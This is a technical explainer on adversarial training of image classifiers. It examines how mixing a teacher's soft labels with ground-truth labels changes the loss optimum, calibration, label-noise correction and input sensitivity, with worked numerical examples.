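# Mixing teacher soft labels with ground-truth labels in adversarial training

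## Adversarial training, soft labels and the mixed target

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on images altered by an attack algorithm. The algorithm changes each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's error. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, call this the most effective empirical defence at present, meaning a defence supported by tests rather than proofs. In standard adversarial training, the altered image keeps the original image's label, which puts all the probability on one class. A smaller body of work uses the same attack but replaces that label with a weighted average of the label and a second model's output.

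### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A neural classifier turns an input x into a list of real numbers, one score per class. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function converts them into probabilities p that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The model predicts the class with the largest logit.

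Training compares p with a target t, which is also a list of probabilities. The usual measure of disagreement is cross-entropy:

CE(t, p) = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ

Most image classifiers learn from one-hot labels, which give probability 1 to the annotated class and 0 to every other class. The cross-entropy sum then reduces to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the annotated class. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. How the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes affects the loss only with a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes.

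### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example x′ is an input within a fixed distance ε of the original input x, chosen to raise the model's loss. Most experiments on mixed labels use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual distance is L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual limit is ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one up or down by at most 8. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, lists a conventionally trained network that correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) but 0.0% of test images under such attacks (its robust accuracy).

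Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max { CE(y, f(x′; θ)) : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

Here f(x′; θ) is the model's output probabilities. The inner step attacks the current model by holding the weights fixed and searching for the permitted input with the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those attacked inputs, as in ordinary training. The two steps alternate batch by batch. If the true maximum loss over the permitted inputs is small enough, no permitted perturbation can fool the model on that image.

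Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack is used to approximate the maximum. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within ε of x and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that is outside the limit back within it, and repeats. Danskin's theorem implies that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at an exact inner maximum is also a valid direction for improving the outer problem. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a better maximum is at least hard to reach by following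 gradients.

Their CIFAR-10 model was trained against seven PGD steps of size 2, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. The same architecture scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, 7.9 percentage points higher. Robust models still lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with conventionally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found a mean loss of 7.6 percentage points.

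### Why the choice of attack matters: AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, and PGD can overestimate it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to PGD's fixed step size and its reliance on cross-entropy. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels almost vanishes, and rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this condition without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein tested a published defence whose gradients were zero almost everywhere and found that PGD worked again once they divided the logits by a constant. A training method that changes a model's confidence, as soft labels can, may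 therefore change its accuracy under PGD even if the model is no more or less robust.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. They tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

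AutoAttack is still the standard test, and Bunzel used its figures to measure robustness in 2026. On RobustBench, the 2017 model has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. In April 2026, the top model in the RobustBench CIFAR-10 table was a much larger network from 2024, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. That network was also trained on 300 million synthetic images, so its lead reflects data and size as well as method.

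### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on test data during long training, or at least do not get much worse, but adversarially trained ones do. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the model throughout training against a ten-step PGD attack. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This late decline in robust test accuracy while robust training accuracy still rises is called robust overfitting. It is usually measured as the best checkpoint's robust test accuracy minus the last checkpoint's, which Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, compute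 under twenty-step PGD. The gap was 8.2 points in the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiment and 22.8 points on ImageNet, a far larger photo dataset, at the smaller perturbation limit of 4/255.

The easiest remedy is to stop early and keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues tried several forms of regularisation and data augmentation, and none of them alone improved significantly on early stopping. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES, a more elaborate loss that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. Early stopping is therefore a fair baseline for any new labelling scheme, since a scheme that beats one-hot labels only at the final epoch may have achieved no more than early stopping would have. However, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) point out in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that robust accuracy and clean accuracy often peak at different epochs, so picking one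 checkpoint means giving up some of one or the other.

### Distillation and temperature

Soft labels came into deep learning mainly as a way to compress models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, a procedure they called distillation. The model that supplies these soft labels is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The probabilities on the wrong classes are useful because they carry information that a one-hot label discards. For example, a photograph of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still much more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

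A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, which leaves the informative part too small to affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T gives a softer output. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their small network made 146 test errors when trained on ground-truth labels alone. When it was also trained to match a large network's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74 errors, compared with 67 for the large network.

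Adversarial distillation trains the student within the min-max problem, so the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on adversarial examples. The teacher need not be larger than the student. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same architecture as the student or is an earlier or averaged copy of the student, and the aim is a better model rather than a smaller one.

### The mixed target

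A teacher makes mistakes, and the annotated label is usually right, so it makes sense to use both. Let q be the teacher's probabilities for the attacked image x′, and y the one-hot label. The mixed target is

t = αq + (1 − α)y

where the mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, is the share given to the teacher. Setting α = 0 recovers standard adversarial training, and at α = 1 the student learns from the teacher alone.

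Hinton and colleagues had considered altering the soft labels in this way but got better results from a weighted sum of two losses, one against the teacher and one against the label. They computed the student's probabilities at a high temperature in the first loss and at T = 1 in the second. When both losses use T = 1 the choice disappears, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes, because cross-entropy is linear in its target:

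α CE(q, p) + (1 − α) CE(y, p) = CE(αq + (1 − α)y, p)

The identity requires the student's temperature to be the same in both terms, but the teacher's temperature can be anything. Label smoothing, an older technique, takes a little probability from the annotated class and spreads it evenly across the classes. This is equivalent to using a mixed target whose teacher gives every class the same probability for every image. Since both methods soften the label, any advantage of a real teacher over label smoothing must come from how the teacher divides the probability among the classes.

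Suppose an attacked image is labeled "cat", and the teacher's logits for cat, dog and deer are 2, 1 and 0. With α = 0.5, the target is calculated as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Mixed target from T = 1 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Teacher at T = 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Mixed target from T = 4 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

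Temperature and mixing weight soften the target differently. Raising T flattens the differences among all three classes, whereas lowering α reduces the teacher's contribution without changing the ratio of dog to deer. Suppose the attack also fools the teacher, swapping its T = 1 probabilities for cat and dog. At α = 0.5, cat still has the higher target probability, 0.62 to 0.33. At α = 0.8, dog has the higher probability, 0.53 to 0.40. When α is below 0.5, the annotated class always has the highest probability, however wrong the teacher is.

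Adversarial training uses the label twice, first to compute the loss that the attack tries to raise and then to train the student on the resulting examples. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat these two uses as separate settings. In the basic version of the mixed target, only the student's training step uses the mixed label, and the attack still uses the one-hot label.

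### Two kinds of wrong label

Annotation noise consists of dataset labels that were wrong before any attack perturbed the images. Implicit label noise arises when a perturbation changes an image's true label distribution but the assigned label stays the same.

Dong and colleagues, who identified the second problem, give a simple case in which the perturbation moves a tenth of the true probability from the annotated class to the others. Copying the old label onto every such image then effectively mislabels about 10% of the training set, even if the annotators made no mistakes. There is some direct evidence that perturbations of the permitted size can do this to real images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the leading model on RobustBench, reports that people also failed to classify many of the attacked images that this model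 got wrong. Those images were the hardest cases for a very strong model, so the result does not show how common the problem is across a whole training set.

### Three claims about the mixed target

The case for mixing rests on more than label noise. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) makes three claims about the mixed target, all concerning the loss function itself.

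- **Mixing gives the loss a finite optimum.** Under a one-hot label the loss can always fall a little further if the annotated class's logit rises relative to the others, so no finite set of logits minimises it. A mixed target that gives every class some probability has its minimum where the student's output equals the target, and finite logits can produce that output.
- **Mixing penalises overconfidence.** A model is overconfident when its predicted probabilities exceed the frequency with which its predictions are right. With a mixed target, raising the top probability beyond the target's own value increases the loss. The penalty corrects overconfidence in the strict sense only so far as the target lies close to the true frequencies.
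- **Mixing may make the model less sensitive to its input, and so more robust.** The local Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which a function's output changes with its input in a neighbourhood of a point. If it equals L, a perturbation of size ε can shift the output by at most L times ε, so at a given logit margin a lower constant leaves an attacker less to work with. Maroto and colleagues put this one cautiously, writing that the penalty on overconfidence "can help" to reduce the constant around the training points. Algebra on the loss settles where the optimum lies, but it takes measurements on trained networks to find out whether they become less sensitive and whether that is what protects them.

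## How the mixed target changes the minimum of the loss

Cross-entropy is the sum of two quantities, and the student can change only one of them. For any target t and output p,

CE(t, p) = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ = H(t) + KL(t‖p)

The entropy H(t) = −Σₖ tₖ log tₖ measures how evenly the target spreads its probability and does not depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(t‖p) = Σₖ tₖ log(tₖ/pₖ) measures how far the output is from the target. It is never negative because log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = pₖ/tₖ, multiplying by tₖ, and summing over the classes with positive target probability gives −KL(t‖p) ≤ Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) ≤ 0, with equality only if p and t agree on every class. The loss is therefore lowest at p = t, where it equals H(t).

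With a one-hot label, the loss reaches its minimum only when the labeled class has a probability of exactly 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite logits because every exponential is positive. The teacher's output comes from a softmax, so it gives every class some probability, and so does any mixed target with α above 0. The student can match such a target exactly with the logits zₖ = log tₖ, plus any constant shared by all classes.

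### The gradient on each logit

Since log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and the target sums to 1, the loss can also take the form −Σₖ tₖzₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative is

∂CE/∂zₖ = pₖ − tₖ

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the paper that introduced label smoothing, derives the same gradient and notes that it always lies between −1 and 1. Training subtracts a multiple of it, so a logit rises when the student's probability is below the target and falls when the probability is above the target.

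With a one-hot label, the gradient is p − 1 for the annotated class's logit, which is always negative, and p for every other logit, which is always positive. Each step therefore raises the annotated logit and lowers all the others, as *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) points out. The steps shrink as the student becomes confident but never change direction. If gradient descent acted directly on the logits of a two-class problem, the margin would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

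A network's logits all depend on the same weights, but one-hot training can still push them to grow without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses linear classifiers, where one-hot training drives the size of the weights towards infinity if a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly. Real training runs stop long before that, so the model's confidence depends partly on the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs.

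With a mixed target, the gradient on the annotated class's logit changes sign once the student gives that class more than its target probability, and further training then lowers the logit. Below the target probability, training still raises the student's confidence in the class, but less strongly than it would with a one-hot label.

### A worked example

Take three classes, with the annotated class first, and a teacher that outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). At α = 0.8 the mixed target is

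0.8 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.2 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.68, 0.24, 0.08)

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the optimal logit margin is ln(0.68/0.24) ≈ 1.04. The table gives the result for other mixing weights and compares the loss at the optimum with that of a very confident student that outputs (0.99, 0.008, 0.002).

| α | Target | Optimal margin | Loss at the optimum | Loss of the confident student |
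|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 2.08 |
| 0.8 | (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) | 1.04 | 0.81 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.67 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0 (never reached) | 0.01 |

At α = 0.8, the confident student's loss is about twice the minimum. The gradient with respect to its logits is (0.31, −0.232, −0.078), so the next gradient descent step would lower the first logit and raise the other two. With a one-hot label, the same student has almost no loss, while a student that outputs (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) has a loss of 0.39. Changing the target therefore reverses which of the two students has the lower loss.

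Once the student is nearly certain of the annotated class, each further unit of margin adds about one minus that class's target probability to the loss, or 0.32 at α = 0.8. A small teacher share makes the optimum finite but does little to discourage confidence. At α = 0.1, each further unit adds only 0.04, and the confident student's loss is within 0.03 of the minimum.

The mixed target keeps the teacher's 3-to-1 probability ratio between the second and third classes, so the optimal gap between their logits is ln 3 for every α above 0. These optimal values don't determine how quickly the output changes between nearby inputs.

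A network also has to fit thousands of images with one set of weights, so it may not be able to match every target. Beck and colleagues show this for linear classifiers with label smoothing and similar penalties. Each example has a finite best logit, but the model generally cannot give every example that value, so training clusters the logits around it as tightly as the data allow. In their simulations with a squared penalty on the logit, switching the penalty on abruptly changed the direction of the weights. Strengthening it then barely changed the direction but kept changing the length. A linear classifier's accuracy depends only on the direction, so in that setting at least, the strength of the softening affects confidence much more than accuracy.

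### Label smoothing as a uniform teacher

If the teacher gives each of K classes probability 1/K, the annotated class has target probability 1 − α + α/K and every other class has α/K. The optimal margin is

ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

*Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (Tang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent formula. For ten classes and α = 0.1, a common amount of smoothing, the margin is ln 91 ≈ 4.5. Trained networks come close to this optimum. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured the gap between the largest logit and the average of the rest in versions of one network trained with and without label smoothing. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value and had fewer extremes.

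Label smoothing gives a finite optimal margin without a trained teacher, but that margin is the same for every image and every wrong class. With a trained teacher, the margin is smaller for images on which the teacher is less confident, and for each image it is smallest for the wrong class to which the teacher gives the highest probability. Tang and colleagues built artificial teachers to separate these effects. One kept the real teacher's probability for the correct class and divided the remainder evenly among the wrong classes, so the margin differed between images but not between wrong classes. They concluded that both kinds of variation matter, as does the smoothing itself.

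Comparing a teacher with label smoothing is therefore the right test of the teacher. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) makes this comparison because smoothing is simpler and needs no second network. The paper also found that networks trained with label smoothing made poor teachers. The formula suggests that this is because such a network learns to give all the wrong classes about the same probability, so its soft labels give the student little more information than label smoothing would.

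### When averaging labels equals averaging losses

The earlier identity between averaging labels and averaging losses holds only if both losses evaluate the student at the same input. Suppose the label term uses the original image x and the teacher term uses the adversarial example x′:

(1 − α) CE(y, p(x)) + α CE(q, p(x′))

The loss now involves two outputs, each with its own target. The optimal p(x′) is the teacher's output q, and the optimal margin for p(x) is again infinite. With the teacher from the worked example, the optimal margin at x′ is 0.69 whatever α is, because α now sets only the relative weight of the two terms. Adversarially Robust Distillation, an earlier method that Maroto and colleagues compare with their own, has this form and uses the teacher's output on the original image.

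In practice the two outputs are not independent, because x and x′ are close together and a robust student should give similar outputs at both. If the outputs were identical, the two losses would combine into one, and the optimum would again be the mixed target. A real student falls between these two cases, and the loss formula alone does not determine where.

The identity also requires the student's temperature to be the same in both terms. When the label term uses a temperature of 1 and the teacher term uses T, the gradient that Tang and colleagues give is, in the notation used here,

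(1 − α)(pₖ − yₖ) + (α/T)(pₖ(T) − qₖ(T))

where p(T) and q(T) are the two models' outputs at temperature T. The factor 1/T weakens the teacher's pull. For two classes, a teacher that outputs (0.6, 0.4) and α = 0.8, the mixed target has an optimal margin of 0.75. The separate losses with T = 4 have their minimum at 2.14. Multiplying the teacher's loss by T², as Hinton and colleagues recommended, brings it back to 0.73. The value of α in one paper may therefore mean something quite different in another.

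### The optimum over many images

One-hot labels teach overconfidence when an image has a single label, but with unlimited data they do not bias training this way. Suppose the same image appeared many times, with labels drawn from its true class distribution P(Y|x). The average one-hot label would then be P(Y|x), and because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the average loss would be CE(P(Y|x), p). If seven in ten labels were "cat", the best output would be 0.7 for cat. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) proves that this average loss has the same minimum whether the student trains on one-hot labels or on the true probabilities, provided the student is flexible enough to represent those probabilities.

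A training set normally contains each image once, with one label. A large network can fit each label separately, which pushes its margin on every image towards infinity. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, saw this in an image classifier, whose confidence kept rising after its accuracy on held-out images had levelled off. They then blended pairs of training images. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, improved when they blended the labels too, but not when they gave each blend the label of the image that contributed more to it. The experiment did not involve attacks, but it suggests that one-hot labels contribute to overconfidence when data are limited.

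Applying the same average to the mixed target gives the population optimum

p* = αq + (1 − α)P(Y|x)

which differs from the true distribution by α(q − P(Y|x)). The student inherits a share α of the teacher's error, and more data do not remove it. If the correct class of an image is almost certain, say P(Y|x) = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the teacher from the worked example at α = 0.8 gives an optimum of about (0.68, 0.24, 0.08). That student is right 98% of the time and reports 68% confidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues likewise found that strong blending left their models underconfident.

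In return for this bias, the student gets a less random target. If each annotated label were replaced, with probability α, by a class drawn from the teacher's predictions, the average label would be the mixed target. Training on this average removes the randomness that sampling from the teacher would add. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*. A teacher close to the true probabilities supplies a less variable target than one-hot labels do, but a biased or badly calibrated teacher pulls the student towards the wrong target.

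A short calculation shows how the trade-off determines α. Let B be the squared distance between the teacher's output and P(Y|x), and let V = 1 − Σₖ P(k|x)² be the average squared distance between a randomly drawn one-hot label and P(Y|x). If the teacher's output does not depend on which label was drawn, the expected squared error of the mixed target is

α²B + (1 − α)²V

which is smallest at α = V/(V + B).

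| True class probabilities | Teacher | α with the smallest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.96 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.48 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.14 |

The same teacher's soft labels should get nearly all the weight on an ambiguous image and very little on a clear one, so no single α suits both. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that the weight should ideally vary with the input. In a synthetic experiment where the true probabilities were known, Morad and colleagues found that the best fixed weight depended on how noisy the teacher's probabilities were.

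A real teacher has usually trained on the same images and labels as the student, so if it has memorised a wrong label, its output repeats the mistake and averaging removes much less of the noise than calculated. The theory in Morad and colleagues' paper may also overstate the benefit of a teacher, since it treats the teacher's errors as random noise that averages to zero. Errors from an attack that fools the teacher in a consistent direction do not average to zero. Fang and colleagues warn that teachers become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, a particular concern for a teacher that has never trained on adversarial examples.

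A teacher's accuracy is also a poor guide to the size of B. In non-adversarial distillation on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, Morad and colleagues modified existing teachers to average their predictions over plausible settings of their weights. This made the teachers about half a percentage point less accurate, but their students improved in 11 of 12 teacher–student pairs.

### What changes when the adversarial example moves

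So far x′ has been fixed, but in adversarial training the attack finds a different x′ whenever the student's weights change, and the teacher gives a different output at the new x′. The gradient p − t is still correct for the current batch, but both the input and its target will be different the next time the same image appears.

A sufficiently flexible student could still match the moving target by matching the mixture at every input within ε of x, and the gradient would then be zero wherever the attack landed. However, matching the target might not give the lowest possible average cross-entropy, because the target's entropy H(t) now depends on where the attack lands. A student could in principle reduce its loss by steering the attack towards inputs on which the teacher is more certain. Training with KL(t‖p) removes the entropy term, so matching the target everywhere gives a loss of zero,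 the lowest possible. Both losses give the same training gradient, because the update treats x′ as fixed.

The attack and the student also optimise different losses, since the attack still uses the one-hot label. Once the student gives the annotated class a higher probability than the mixed target does, an attack could increase the mixed loss by raising that probability further, which would make the image easier to classify. Increasing the one-hot loss always means lowering that probability. However, the procedure no longer minimises the maximum of a single loss, so Danskin's theorem does not justify the update even in the idealised case.

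The population optimum also changes. The one-hot label comes from the original image, and the teacher's soft label is computed from the altered one. With unlimited data, the one-hot label's contribution to the optimum is the distribution of original labels among the images that the attack turns into x′. If the perturbation has changed what the image shows, that distribution is wrong for x′, so one-hot training is also biased. Dong and colleagues described this as implicit label noise.

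### Who wins when teacher and label disagree

Let y be the annotated class and r a different class that the teacher prefers. Class r has the higher probability in the mixed target when αq_r > αq_y + (1 − α), which rearranges to

q_r − q_y > (1 − α)/α

The left side is the teacher's lead, the difference between its probabilities for its preferred class and for the annotated class. To override the label, the teacher needs a lead above 0.67 at α = 0.6, 0.25 at α = 0.8, and 0.11 at α = 0.9. The lead cannot exceed 1, so the teacher cannot override the label at α = 0.5 or below. Label smoothing corresponds to a uniform teacher, which has no lead, so it can reduce the weight on a wrong label but cannot replace the label.

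Suppose the teacher outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the label is the first class. The teacher's top class leads the labelled class by 0.3, and at α = 0.8 the target is (0.44, 0.48, 0.08), which favours the second class. If the annotator made a mistake, or the perturbation changed the image's class, the mixture has corrected the label. If the attack instead caused the teacher to misclassify the image, the mixture trains the student to repeat the error. Lowering α to 0.7 gives (0.51, 0.42, 0.07), which favours the labelled class whether or not the label is right. Maroto and colleagues present the label's share as a way to correct the teacher's mistakes, while the argument from label noise relies on the teacher to correct the label. Both corrections depend on the value of α at which the target's top class switches, so lowering α to correct more of the teacher's mistakes also preserves more wrong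 labels.

Overriding the label helps on balance only if the teacher is right in most of the cases where its lead exceeds the threshold. That depends on how often the teacher and the labels are wrong. If 1% of labels were wrong and the attack fooled the teacher on 20% of training images, teacher errors would outnumber label errors 20 to 1. A high α would then do more harm than good unless the teacher's lead was usually small when it was wrong and large when it was right.

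Raising the temperature also affects the outcome, because it shrinks the teacher's lead for its top class. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the fooled teacher's probability for dog was 0.42 higher than for cat at T = 1, enough to override the label at α = 0.8. At T = 4 the lead is only 0.09, and the labelled class keeps the highest probability in the mixed target unless α exceeds about 0.92. A higher temperature can therefore stop a confidently wrong teacher from overriding a correct label without reducing the teacher's share, but it can also stop a correct teacher from overriding a wrong label.

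The threshold determines which class the target favours on one training image, but a student that has learned from similar images may still predict a different class. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) works out when a model distilled repeatedly from itself classifies a mislabelled image correctly. The analysis uses the average label of all training images that share a true class, so a wrong label is easier to overcome when most other images in that class are labelled correctly.

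## Whether a softer target makes the model less sensitive to its input

A mixed target gives the logit margin a finite optimum. Maroto and colleagues suggested that it can therefore also lower the model's local Lipschitz constant, or "slope" for short, which measures how sensitive the model is to its input.

### Slope of the output, slope of the loss

Work on adversarial training uses the name "Lipschitz constant" for at least three quantities, and a limit on one need not limit the others.

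Sensitivity here means how fast the output changes as the image changes, with the weights held fixed. The output can be either the logits or the probabilities. Nair proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) that the output of softmax changes by at most half as much as its input under any of the usual distance measures, so the slope in probabilities is at most half the slope in logits, and it can be far less. With two classes, the largest possible factor at a given output is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either class. This factor is 0.39 at a logit margin of 1.04 and 0.002 at a margin of 6.9. A very confident network can therefore have steep logits and almost constant probabilities. For the same slope in logits, the probabilities can change about 190 times as fast at the smaller margin as at the larger one.

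The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, which gradient attacks follow. By the chain rule, this gradient is Jᵀ(p − y) for the one-hot loss, where J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel. If the first class is annotated, two students with the same J might output (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) and (0.99, 0.008, 0.002). The vector p − y is about 31 times as long for the first student and points in nearly the same direction, so its loss is roughly 31 times as steep. The confident student's loss is flat only because p − y is almost zero, and such vanishing gradients lead PGD to overestimate robustness.

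Finally, one can measure how steeply the loss changes with the weights while the image stays fixed. This slope affects how stable training is, but it does not limit how strongly the trained network responds to an altered image.

### The argument for a lower slope

The case for the claim is a short derivation. Take two training images of different classes, a and b, at distance d from each other. Suppose the model keeps a logit margin of at least m for the correct class everywhere within ε of each image. The logit of a minus the logit of b is then at least m throughout the first ball and at most −m throughout the second. The balls are d − 2ε apart at their closest, so somewhere between them the slope of this logit difference must be at least

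2m / (d − 2ε)

Suppose the images are 48 apart in L∞ distance on the 0–255 scale and ε = 8, which leaves a gap of 32. The optimal margin in the worked example at α = 0.8 is m = 1.04, so the logit difference has to change by 2.08 across the gap, or 0.065 per unit of colour value on average. A margin of m = 6.9, which makes the annotated class about a thousand times as probable as its rival, requires a change of 13.8, or 0.43 per unit on average.

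With one-hot labels, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so the minimum slope rises as long as training can raise the margin. With a softer target, the optimal margin is finite, and raising the margin past it no longer lowers the loss. The effect on the slope should be strongest for images close to an image of another class, because the gap is in the denominator. Adversarial training makes the gap smaller. Without the two balls, the same margins would need average slopes of only 0.043 and 0.29. If d is 2ε or less, the balls touch or overlap, and no classifier can keep a positive margin throughout both.

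However, the formula gives only a minimum. A network with a small margin can still have a steep, irregular output between the two images or inside one of the balls, and the target does not prevent this at inputs the attack never reaches.

### Margin divided by slope

A lower slope doesn't by itself make a classifier harder to fool. Halving every logit halves the slope and leaves every prediction unchanged, on attacked images as well as clean ones, because the margin has also halved. What matters is the ratio of the two, as a standard bound makes explicit. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, credit it to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write it as

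R(x) = M(x) / (√2 L)

Here M(x) is the logit margin of a correctly classified image x, L is the Lipschitz constant of the logits in Euclidean distance, and R(x) is the certified radius. No perturbation shorter than R(x) can change the prediction. A perturbation of length r moves the logit vector by at most Lr, and the difference between two entries of a vector changes by at most √2 times the distance the vector moves. The perturbation can therefore change the prediction only if √2 Lr is at least M(x).

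Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant after training to correct a model's confidence. Chiron and colleagues use the bound to show that this cannot improve robustness, because the constant divides both M(x) and L and therefore cancels.

It also cancels in the example with two images. If both students cross the gap at the lowest possible slope, the softer student has a margin of 1.04 and a slope of 0.065 at the edge of the ball, while the other has a margin of 6.9 and a slope of 0.43. Both reach the decision boundary after a further 16 units, halfway across the gap, so they are equally robust even though the softer student's slope is less than a sixth of the other's.

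This does not settle the matter, because a softer target acts during training, when the scale of the logits can affect what the network learns. Chiron and colleagues took a network with its Lipschitz constant limited to 1 and found that its confidence best matched its accuracy when they multiplied its logits by about 1.85. When they trained separate networks under different limits, the best match came at a limit of about 32. The two numbers would agree if the limit during training only rescaled the logits. The network with a limit of 32 was also more accurate on clean images, at 86.7% compared with 63.1%. A softer target might likewise reduce the slope and the margin by different amounts, and the form of the loss does not determine which would shrink more.

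### The student inherits part of the teacher's slope

Another derivation points the opposite way from the claim. Suppose the student matches the mixed target at every input within ε of x, with the teacher evaluated at the attacked image. Then throughout the ball

p(x′) = αq(x′) + (1 − α)y

The label y is constant, so the derivative of p with respect to the input is α times the derivative of q, and the student's probabilities have α times the teacher's slope. A student that matched a one-hot label throughout the ball would have zero slope there, although softmax can only approach this. Inside the ball, a larger α makes the student more sensitive unless the teacher's output is flat.

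Suppose an attack changes the teacher's soft label from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the ground-truth label is the first class. The table shows the target before and after the attack, and the margin between the first two classes.

| α | Target at x | Target at x′ | Fall in the first class's probability | Margin at x | Margin at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
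| 0.8 | (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) | (0.44, 0.48, 0.08) | 0.24 | 1.04 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) | 0.15 | 1.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) | (0.93, 0.06, 0.01) | 0.03 | 3.47 | 2.74 |

The student's probability falls in proportion to α, as the derivation requires, but its margin does not. At α = 0.1, the student's probability falls a tenth as much as the teacher's, while its margin falls by 0.72, just over half the teacher's fall of 1.39. The apparent effect of α on sensitivity therefore depends on whether probabilities or logits are measured. The student is safe at α = 0.1 because its margin is large compared with the change.

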